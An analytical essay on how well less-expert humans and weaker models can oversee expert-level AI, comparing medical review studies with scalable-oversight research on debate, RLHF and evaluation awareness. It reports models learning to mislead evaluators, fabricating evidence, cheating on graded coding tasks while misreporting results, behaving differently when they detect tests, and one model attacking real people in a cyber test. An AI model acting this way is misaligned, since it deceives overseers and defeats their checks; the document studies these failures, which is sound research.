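In 2026, several medical journals published arguments that a doctor's review is a poor safeguard. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the endocrinologist accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means more paperwork and, if the AI is right, harm to the patient and legal liability for the doctor.

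The doctor in this example is a specialist who may well be right but has a personal reason to give in. Experiments leave out this pressure because participants face no lawsuits over invented cases. The pressure would lower both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. More broadly, Toro-Tobon complains that the arrangement moves responsibility for safe AI from developers to doctors who are already short of time.

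In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, Abulibdeh (2026) similarly argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to quick approval. The editorial *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) focuses on accuracy instead, citing complex reasoning tasks on which AI alone beat people who had access to the same AI. It argues that these results conflict with the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics. But as Charles Friedman stated it in 2009, the theorem holds only that a person with a computer should do better than the same person without one, as Everett's clinicians did.

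Defenders of review mostly accept that it often works badly, and propose to improve it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. Meeting these conditions would answer much of Toro-Tobon's and Abulibdeh's criticism. But they don't include skill at the medical task itself, so a primary care physician could meet all four and still be unable to tell a rare lymphoma from eczema.

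Another defence is that a doctor knows things that the system's developers and regulators can't. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides the work of governing medical AI between central bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the hospital, and the individual clinician, who presumably knows the patient and the local health system. The Boston results partly support this, because the clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's. Such knowledge is a stronger reason to have doctors adapt a plan to the patient than to have them overrule the diagnosis.

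The experiments therefore support the critics on diagnosis more than on other parts of care. Reviewers did well when they could compare a statement with a transcript or knew something about the patient's circumstances, but they did worst when they had to decide whether a plausible diagnosis was correct.

### What the rules assume about the reviewer

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon. The laws behind such recommendations differ in what they require of the reviewer.

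In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on decision support, which it revised in January 2026, explains how it applies this condition. (Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.)

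The condition concerns what the software shows, and relies on the assumption that a professional who sees the basis for an answer can judge the answer. It applies equally to a dermatologist and a primary care physician looking at the same advice about skin. Chanda's experiment casts doubt on the assumption even for specialists, because physicians abandoned most of their right answers when shown a wrong answer with a source that seemed to support it.

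The EU's AI Act is more explicit about the people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't define competence for particular tasks, so the hospital has to decide whether a generalist is competent enough. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to August 2028.

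American health insurance rules come closest to matching the reviewer to the case. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the public programme for older and disabled people. Before such a plan refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with expertise in a field appropriate to that treatment must review the decision. If the patient appeals, the reviewer must be a physician with such expertise, though not necessarily in the same specialty as the patient's own doctor. Since January 2025, California law has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case may do so.

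These insurance rules protect patients from wrongful refusals. They don't require the same expert review when an AI tool recommends approving a treatment that the patient doesn't need.

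## Experiments with non-experts judging expert-level answers outside medicine

People outside medicine also have to approve work they couldn't have produced themselves. AI researchers have run oversight experiments with science questions, short stories, computer programs and research proposals. Most of the overseers were laypeople, students or weaker AI models, so the gap in knowledge was often wider than the one between a general pathologist and a dermatopathologist.

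### Graduate science questions

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Experts in each field wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. Other experts and skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes found afterwards. It reports that the outsiders got 34% right, although they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question and could use the web freely.

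Each question has four options, so someone who guessed every time would score 25% on average. If a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the outsiders knew 12% of the answers and the experts 53%, a gap of 41 percentage points, compared with 31 in their raw scores.

As with the mole biopsies, the choice of questions widened the gap, because the writers wanted questions that outsiders would fail. AI developers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset containing only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Comparing those experts and outsiders on Diamond would be meaningless, because the questions were chosen based on their answers.

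GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the set came out. The best models now score near the maximum even on much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

The non-experts who took GPQA answered questions and did not check anyone else's answers. But their scores show what would happen if non-experts checked a model's answers by redoing the work. A non-expert who rejected every answer that differed from their own would reject about two-thirds of the correct ones. To be useful on questions like these, non-experts need a way to judge an answer other than solving the question alone.

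### People with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of sandwiching to see whether a chatbot could provide that help. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot they could question freely, then another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other group worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They could see the story but had only five minutes, which is not enough time to read it all.

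| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the chatbot | 75 | 77 |
| Vote of four people with the chatbot | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90 | 94 |

The chatbot closed 55% of the gap on exam questions and 63% on story questions. People with the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot alone, whereas in the medical studies by Chanda and Everett, the AI alone scored higher than doctors who used it.

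The chatbot's low accuracy may explain much of this difference. Even with the best method, it was right only about two-thirds of the time. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had a break-even point of 73%, so they too would have improved on a model this inaccurate. The result fits the earlier calculations, but it doesn't show that the same people could improve on a model that is right 90% of the time.

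The participants could also investigate more freely than a doctor who receives a finished diagnosis. Some asked the chatbot for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and one of them wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions to see whether the chatbot would contradict itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation they could check against the text. They learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

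The participants still accepted some confidently stated falsehoods. On the exam questions, using the chatbot raised their average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%. The four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. If a company had sent only the answers below that level to an expert, it would have missed about 16 errors.

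The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% on their own, much better than the others, and beat the chatbot, so the chatbot's ability was not between theirs and an expert's. Participants learned the right answer after every question, but people overseeing a model better than any expert could not. MMLU's creators estimated, rather than measured, the 90% accuracy of experts on the exam questions.

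### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

An AI model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, but in a debate the judge also hears the case against each answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on harder questions from QuALITY. The debaters had read the story each question was about, but the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and up to 900 words of argument. Software marked quotations that came from the story, so debaters couldn't pass off invented ones as genuine.

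For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers had trained the 21 human judges and selected them for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

| Percentage correct | People | AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| One adviser | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| With the story itself | at least 89 | 93 |

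The human judges in the debates did almost as well as people who could read the story, and they had a good sense of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, the remaining 65% were right 94% of the time. These figures imply that the judges were unsure about roughly two-thirds of their errors but less than a third of their right answers. The internal medicine residents, by contrast, wanted help almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong. Escalating the answers that the debate judges doubted would therefore waste much less of an expert's time than escalating the cases where the residents wanted help.

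Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. With more persuasive models, AI judges became more accurate when the models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised them. A doctor who receives one diagnosis with one set of reasons is like a judge with a single adviser.

However, these judges lacked only information. They could understand the story once they had it, whereas a primary care physician may look at the same photograph as a dermatologist and still not see what it shows. Debaters could also prove what was in the story by quoting it. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

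Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on tasks where the judge lacked skill rather than information. All their judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, as in Khan's experiment. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions from GPQA, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

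Debate helped most judges when a text was hidden from them, though they did better still when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. Of the three judges weaker than the debaters, one did better with a debate than when it answered alone, one showed no significant difference, and the weakest did worse.

Kenton and colleagues also let a single adviser choose which answer to argue for, as an AI model normally would. The judges were equally likely to be convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In the terms used for doctors, *s* equaled *f*, which means approval contains no information about the model. In a debate, the judges spotted wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

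These two experiments are early evidence, and they used models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debates would help judges more if the judges were trained to evaluate them. So far, the evidence that debate helps is stronger for overseers who lack a document than for those who lack expertise.

### When a model learns from its overseers' approval

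Overseers' judgments may also change the model they oversee. Developers often train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If the raters miss some kinds of mistakes, the main model can improve its ratings by making them.

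In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training. They asked 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers to QuALITY questions. For each question, they had three minutes to look at the story, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. Another ten people, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

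Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of their answers that the evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The researchers trained the story model in two ways, with ratings of arguments about such stories or with general ratings of chatbots.

| | Catch rate (*s*) before | Catch rate after | Judgments wrong before | Judgments wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
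| Stories, task-specific ratings | 0.59 | 0.35 | 43% | 59% |
| Stories, general ratings | 0.53 | 0.30 | 41% | 48% |
| Programs | 0.70 | 0.52 | 31% | 46% |

On the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 50% to 62% more of its wrong answers afterwards. In the first row, they did worse than a coin flip. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

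The story model had learned to fabricate more convincing evidence, pick favourable quotations and keep its arguments consistent. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which tended to be simple. In one case, a trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, less than half as many as the earlier version, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

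The experiment used small models and short time limits. The programs the students judged came from a model that the researchers had rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed ratings and not from training itself.

This means an organisation's reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors even when they are as skilled and careful as before. This is a particular risk if the developer uses their approvals to train the next version. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, nobody had selected the wrong diagnoses for their ability to get past a doctor.

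### How success changes with the overseer's ability

One assumption in the medical argument is that a bigger gap in ability makes oversight less successful. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured that relationship by having AI models of different strengths play games against each other. One model, the "Houdini", tries to get around the oversight, and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard has to notice it.

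They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is *E*<sub>H</sub> and the Guard's is *E*<sub>G</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

A Guard 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in 11. The models also had ratings for general ability, based on which of two models' answers users preferred. Engels and colleagues plotted skill at each game against general ability and proposed a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all. Above that level, its skill rises steadily until it plays so well that more ability doesn't help.

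From the fitted curves, they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general rating were 400 points lower:

| Game | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These rates already account for help from intermediate models, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

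The same difference in general ability leads to very different results in different tasks. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger models were better at writing a flawed program that still worked. There is therefore no general rule for converting an accuracy gap into a catch rate, so a clinic can't work out how well its physicians will oversee a model just from how much more accurate the model is.

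The rates probably understate how well people catch ordinary mistakes, because the researchers instructed the Houdinis to defeat the Guards. All the players were AI models. Success rates in different games are also hard to compare, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in a two-sided debate but much less often in Mafia.

### Judging research without an answer key

Much expert work has no known right answer, unlike science questions and programs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

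At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgment after the discussion, researchers from outside that pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Some of the original disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

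For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most of the others scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

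The 77% measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better and that the researchers' mistakes are independent. Two researchers who were each right 87% of the time would then agree on 77% of the pairs, and a model that matched one of them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. The gap in accuracy would be 23 points, compared with 17 points for agreement. But if researchers share wrong assumptions about which methods will work, an estimate based on their agreement will overstate their accuracy.

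Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions (69%) than on the other 18, of which its overall score implies it got only about four right. The models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. A person without expertise might easily do the same, because seeing whether a proposal answers a question is much easier than judging whether the research would work.

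A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. They might have agreed more if they could have looked into the earlier research.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared research proposals by AI agents with papers that people published that year, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, so a reviewer who could judge only presentation would underestimate how far behind they were.

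AI judges can also be far too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a Llama model judged research proposals that experts had marked as sound or weak. With ordinary instructions, it caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and raised no false alarms on the sound ones. Instructions to be strict raised its catch rate to 55.6% and its false-alarm rate to 25.6%. By the earlier formula, with a correction rate of 1, the strict version would still lower the accuracy of work that was already more than about 68% right.

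Recent evidence about people who have AI help is more limited. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports a test with sabotaged research code in which people assisted by a language model did slightly worse than the best AI model alone.

Researchers can sometimes avoid relying on such judgments. When Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct specific faults in other models, it used automated tests to check whether each method worked. The agents could have found flaws in the tests, but they had no human reviewer to persuade. Such tests can't be used for a proposal whose value will be clear only years later.

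### The gaps side by side

The table shows these results alongside some of the medical ones. The first two columns give percentages, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures where possible.

| Task | Less expert | More expert | Gap (points) | What the percentages measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate science questions | 34 | 65 | 31 | Correct choice of four, with web access |
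| Exam questions, no help | 57 | 90 | 33 | Correct choice of four; expert score estimated |
| Exam questions, with a chatbot | 75 | 90 | 15 | Same |
| Hidden story, no help | 60 | 89 | 29 | Correct choice of two; "more expert" means having the story |
| Hidden story, with a debate | 88 | 89 | 1 | Same |
| Research proposals | 60 | 77 | 17 | Agreement with a researcher; the "less expert" judge is an AI model |
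| Breast biopsies | 75 | 90 | 15 | Agreement with a panel that included the experts |
| Mole biopsies | 47 | 60 | 12 | Agreement with a separate panel |
| Skin photographs | 19 | 38 | 19 | Correct disease among three guesses |
| Melanomas identified | 50 | 86 | 36 | Sensitivity only, pooled from many studies |
| Wrong X-ray diagnoses | 38 | 50 | 13 | Catch rate for advice from someone else |

Without help, the gaps on exams, science questions and hidden stories are around 30 points, compared with 12 to 19 for the biopsies and skin photographs as a whole. One would expect larger gaps when laypeople or outsiders replace qualified doctors. Gaps in medicine are similar on the most difficult categories, such as atypia in breast biopsies (32 points).

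Guessing makes the non-medical gaps look smaller than they are. Correcting for this as for GPQA increases the 29-point gap for hidden stories to 58 points, because someone who knew nothing would still score 50%. The correction isn't suitable for biopsies, because an unsure pathologist doesn't pick a category at random.

Only the X-ray row measures how well people reject someone else's wrong answers, which is the overseer's job. The closest non-medical figures are the catch rates in Wen's experiment, which were 0.53 to 0.70 before the models learned from approval and 0.30 to 0.52 afterwards. The rates for both groups of doctors fall within the second range. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because Wen's evaluators had limited time and the story readers could have caught half of the errors by guessing at random. But in both settings, people who had the evidence accepted a large share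 of the wrong answers.

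## Where the comparison with medicine holds and where it fails

The similar catch rates of laypeople and doctors don't establish the fourth premise of the argument from medicine, that overseers are to expert-level models what generalists are to specialists. Some differences between AI models and medical specialists should raise an overseer's catch rate above the medical figures, and others should lower it below them.

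### Proofs that a computer can check

A general pathologist can't run a biopsy slide like a program to check a diagnosis. Mathematicians can do something close to this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small core program, the kernel, checks the whole proof, so the person or model that wrote it doesn't need to be reliable. The kernel catches nearly all errors in a proof's steps, though Lean's developers have had to fix at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

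The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one that somebody wanted to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. According to the theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, which would at least alert its author. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

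A Lean expert can usually spot such slips by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom Math recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that matter, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. Still, an expert has to check only about 2% of the code, as if the physician in the forearm example had only to confirm that the model had looked at the right patch of skin.

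Much of the work in OpenAI's October 2026 release still falls outside such checks. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts had some. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 (13%) had code that left out the paper's main result. If that share holds for all the manuscripts with code, a computer could confirm the main result of at most about two in five of the 722.

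That proportion will probably rise, because writing the code no longer takes a specialist in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Medicine has only partial equivalents, such as the transcripts that helped physicians correct AMIE's notes but not its diagnoses. The medical figures for judging diagnoses are too pessimistic for questions that people can settle by using a machine or consulting a document.

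### Questioning the model and testing the reviewer

A model can answer far more follow-up questions about a case than a busy dermatologist would. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), who tested AI agents on theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*, expect that even the weakest agents would become much more accurate if researchers examined their output and asked for refinements. They have expert physicists in mind, but the laypeople who questioned a chatbot in the early sandwiching experiment also did better than the chatbot alone.

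Questioning a model is a limited check on its work. Asking the same model again often produces the same mistake, as with the AI judges whose repeated votes were almost worthless. The model's account of its own work may also be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. An automated grader marked some solutions as cheating. The model had reported numbers that differed slightly but materially from the ones in its code. Because its explanations seemed honest, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, and an overseer who read only the explanations would have approved the work.

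An organisation can also measure its reviewers, which few hospitals do. A clinic could take AI diagnoses that later tests have confirmed, change some of them to plausible wrong ones, and mix them all into a physician's queue. If the physician truly catches 40% of errors, the rate measured on 100 altered diagnoses would usually fall between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to distinguish this physician from one who catches 70%. The share of unaltered diagnoses that the physician rejects would give the false-alarm rate. The clinic could then tell physicians what they had missed, or stop asking for approvals that do more harm than good.

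Most doctors in the medical experiments had no such feedback, so an organisation that provides it may get better results than they did. But planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant.

### Mistakes that a colleague would not make

Doctors know where other doctors go wrong. A radiologist who knows that people overlook shadows behind the heart can look there first. Knowing how people go wrong may be of little use in checking a model's work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked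 directly, that an attack would harm real people. A manager who has supervised human security testers would have had little reason to watch for that mistake.

The mistakes in the physics test became harder to see as the agents got better. An expert would have noticed some of the weaker agents' errors at once, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made subtler errors. In one, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified. A reviewer who looked up the paper would have found the numbers and might well have been reassured, much as the dermatology physicians were when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it.

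An overseer may not share a model's unfamiliar mistakes, which is an advantage. General pathologists often misread the same slides as each other, so a second general pathologist adds little. If a model fails on different cases from its overseer, the overseer is well placed to catch those failures, but only by working out their own answer. The doctors in the chest X-ray experiment often didn't do this. Reviewers who look mainly for familiar signs of trouble will probably catch fewer of a model's mistakes than the medical catch rates suggest.

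### Models that keep changing

A dermatologist's lead over a family doctor probably changes little from year to year, because both have done most of their training. But a model's lead over people can change within months, as it did when physicians could no longer improve on the health advice of OpenAI's models.

By the break-even formula, an overseer who repairs a constant share of errors has to cut false alarms by about half each time the model's error rate halves. If the overseer repairs half of the errors, the limit on false alarms is 5.6% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 2.6% for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Some overseers may do this by learning to trust the model more, but they will then tend to catch fewer errors.

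Training a model on its reviewers' approvals can improve its answers, but it can also teach the model to make its wrong answers more convincing, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A dermatologist may also learn what colleagues let through, but developers use approvals to adjust the model directly, which nobody does to a dermatologist's brain.

Machine checks withstand this kind of change better than people do. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, however skilled its author is, but the practical burden of checking still grows. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest model can formalise the theorem in 30 hours. Computers can keep up with that much code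 more easily than the people who have to read the definitions.

### Models that notice a test

A hospital that wants to know a model's accuracy will probably test it on cases with known answers. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does with patients. A long-standing worry about testing models is that they can tell when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

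Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked about tests, these figures don't show how often they think about the possibility unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

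Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. A test that the model always recognised would therefore understate its cheating almost fivefold. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These results come from one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

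*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found a smaller difference. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. In one episode it suspected a test and reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

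Developers' own reports don't settle how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

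All of this research concerns misbehaviour, not diagnostic accuracy, and a model has no obvious reason to diagnose test patients more carefully than real ones. A hospital can still reduce the risk of this by measuring accuracy on ordinary cases whose outcome becomes known later, since these look no different from the rest of the model's work. The doctors in the medical experiments also knew that they were in a study, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Unlike doctors, though, models are expected to get better at recognising tests every few months.

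### When the experts are wrong

The argument from medicine works only if someone is more expert than the overseer. Dermatopathologists supply the correct diagnoses for mole biopsies, and generalists can send them difficult cases. If a model becomes more accurate than every available expert, both arrangements start to fail.

Chandra and colleagues met an early form of this problem. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that would be hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. The researchers at first marked several of these 49 answers as wrong, then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected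 them, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

Chandra and colleagues don't give the number, but if it was five, Astra would have scored 44 out of 50 at first, with six apparent errors. An overseer who rejected all six answers would have matched the original answer key perfectly, but five of the six rejections would have been mistakes.

The same thing happens with any imperfect answer key once the model becomes more accurate than the people who wrote it. Take a yes-or-no question, a panel that is right 95% of the time, and a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's:

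| Model's true accuracy | Score against the panel | Share of apparent errors that are really the panel's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

In the last two rows, an expert who changes the model's answer to match the panel's usually makes it worse. The two models also get nearly the same score, although one makes twice as many errors as the other.

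The physicists could settle their disputes by going through a calculation again and finding the faulty step. Finding an error is easier than getting the calculation right the first time, so experts may be able to judge a model's answers for some time after it has overtaken them. But the physicists had a reason to look again only where Astra disagreed with the key. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would still have counted as correct.

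Pathologists have no equivalent of the faulty step. If a model correctly recognised an early melanoma in a slide that every panel member considered harmless, its answer would count as an error unless the patient's later health proved it right. The generalist would have nobody to refer the case to, because the specialists would also lack the expertise to judge that slide. The physics test had a similar problem, to a lesser degree. Chandra and colleagues don't believe that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so anyone overseeing the agent's work on all of them would have been outside their own field most of the time.

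The experts still had a role that the test didn't measure. Chandra and colleagues find current agents poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard. They admit that they can't quantify this and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

### A legal brief, a program and a treatment plan

Depending on the work, the medical catch rates can be a floor (overseers should do at least this well), a ceiling (they will do no better) or no guide at all. For example, a lawyer who mostly handles property sales may have to approve an AI-written brief in a patent case. The lawyer can check that every case the brief cites exists and is quoted accurately. The medical figures are a floor for those errors, because finding them is like comparing a clinical note with a transcript.

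The medical figures are no guide to how well the lawyer will judge the argument, because the medical studies depend on a reference standard and a brief doesn't have one. The court's decision can't serve as the standard, since a good brief may lose and a judge may accept a weak one. The other side's lawyers will look for flaws, as in a debate between AI models, but only after the lawyer has filed the brief. At most, the medical figures are a reason for some caution about citations, because a real case that seems to support a wrong point may be more persuasive than no case at all.

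When an overseer knows what a program should do and can test it, the medical figures are a lower bound on the overseer's accuracy. Even after the model had learned from approval, the students in Wen's experiment caught a larger share of wrong programs than the internal and emergency physicians did of wrong X-ray diagnoses. Proof can sometimes replace testing. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input.

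The comparison with medicine fails for security holes, which ordinary tests won't reveal. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who has used successive Claude models to find flaws in Firefox and says each round leaves fewer and subtler ones. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. A non-specialist reading the code unaided has little chance of finding flaws like these, so the overseer needs another model or a proof to check security, and the medical figures don't apply.

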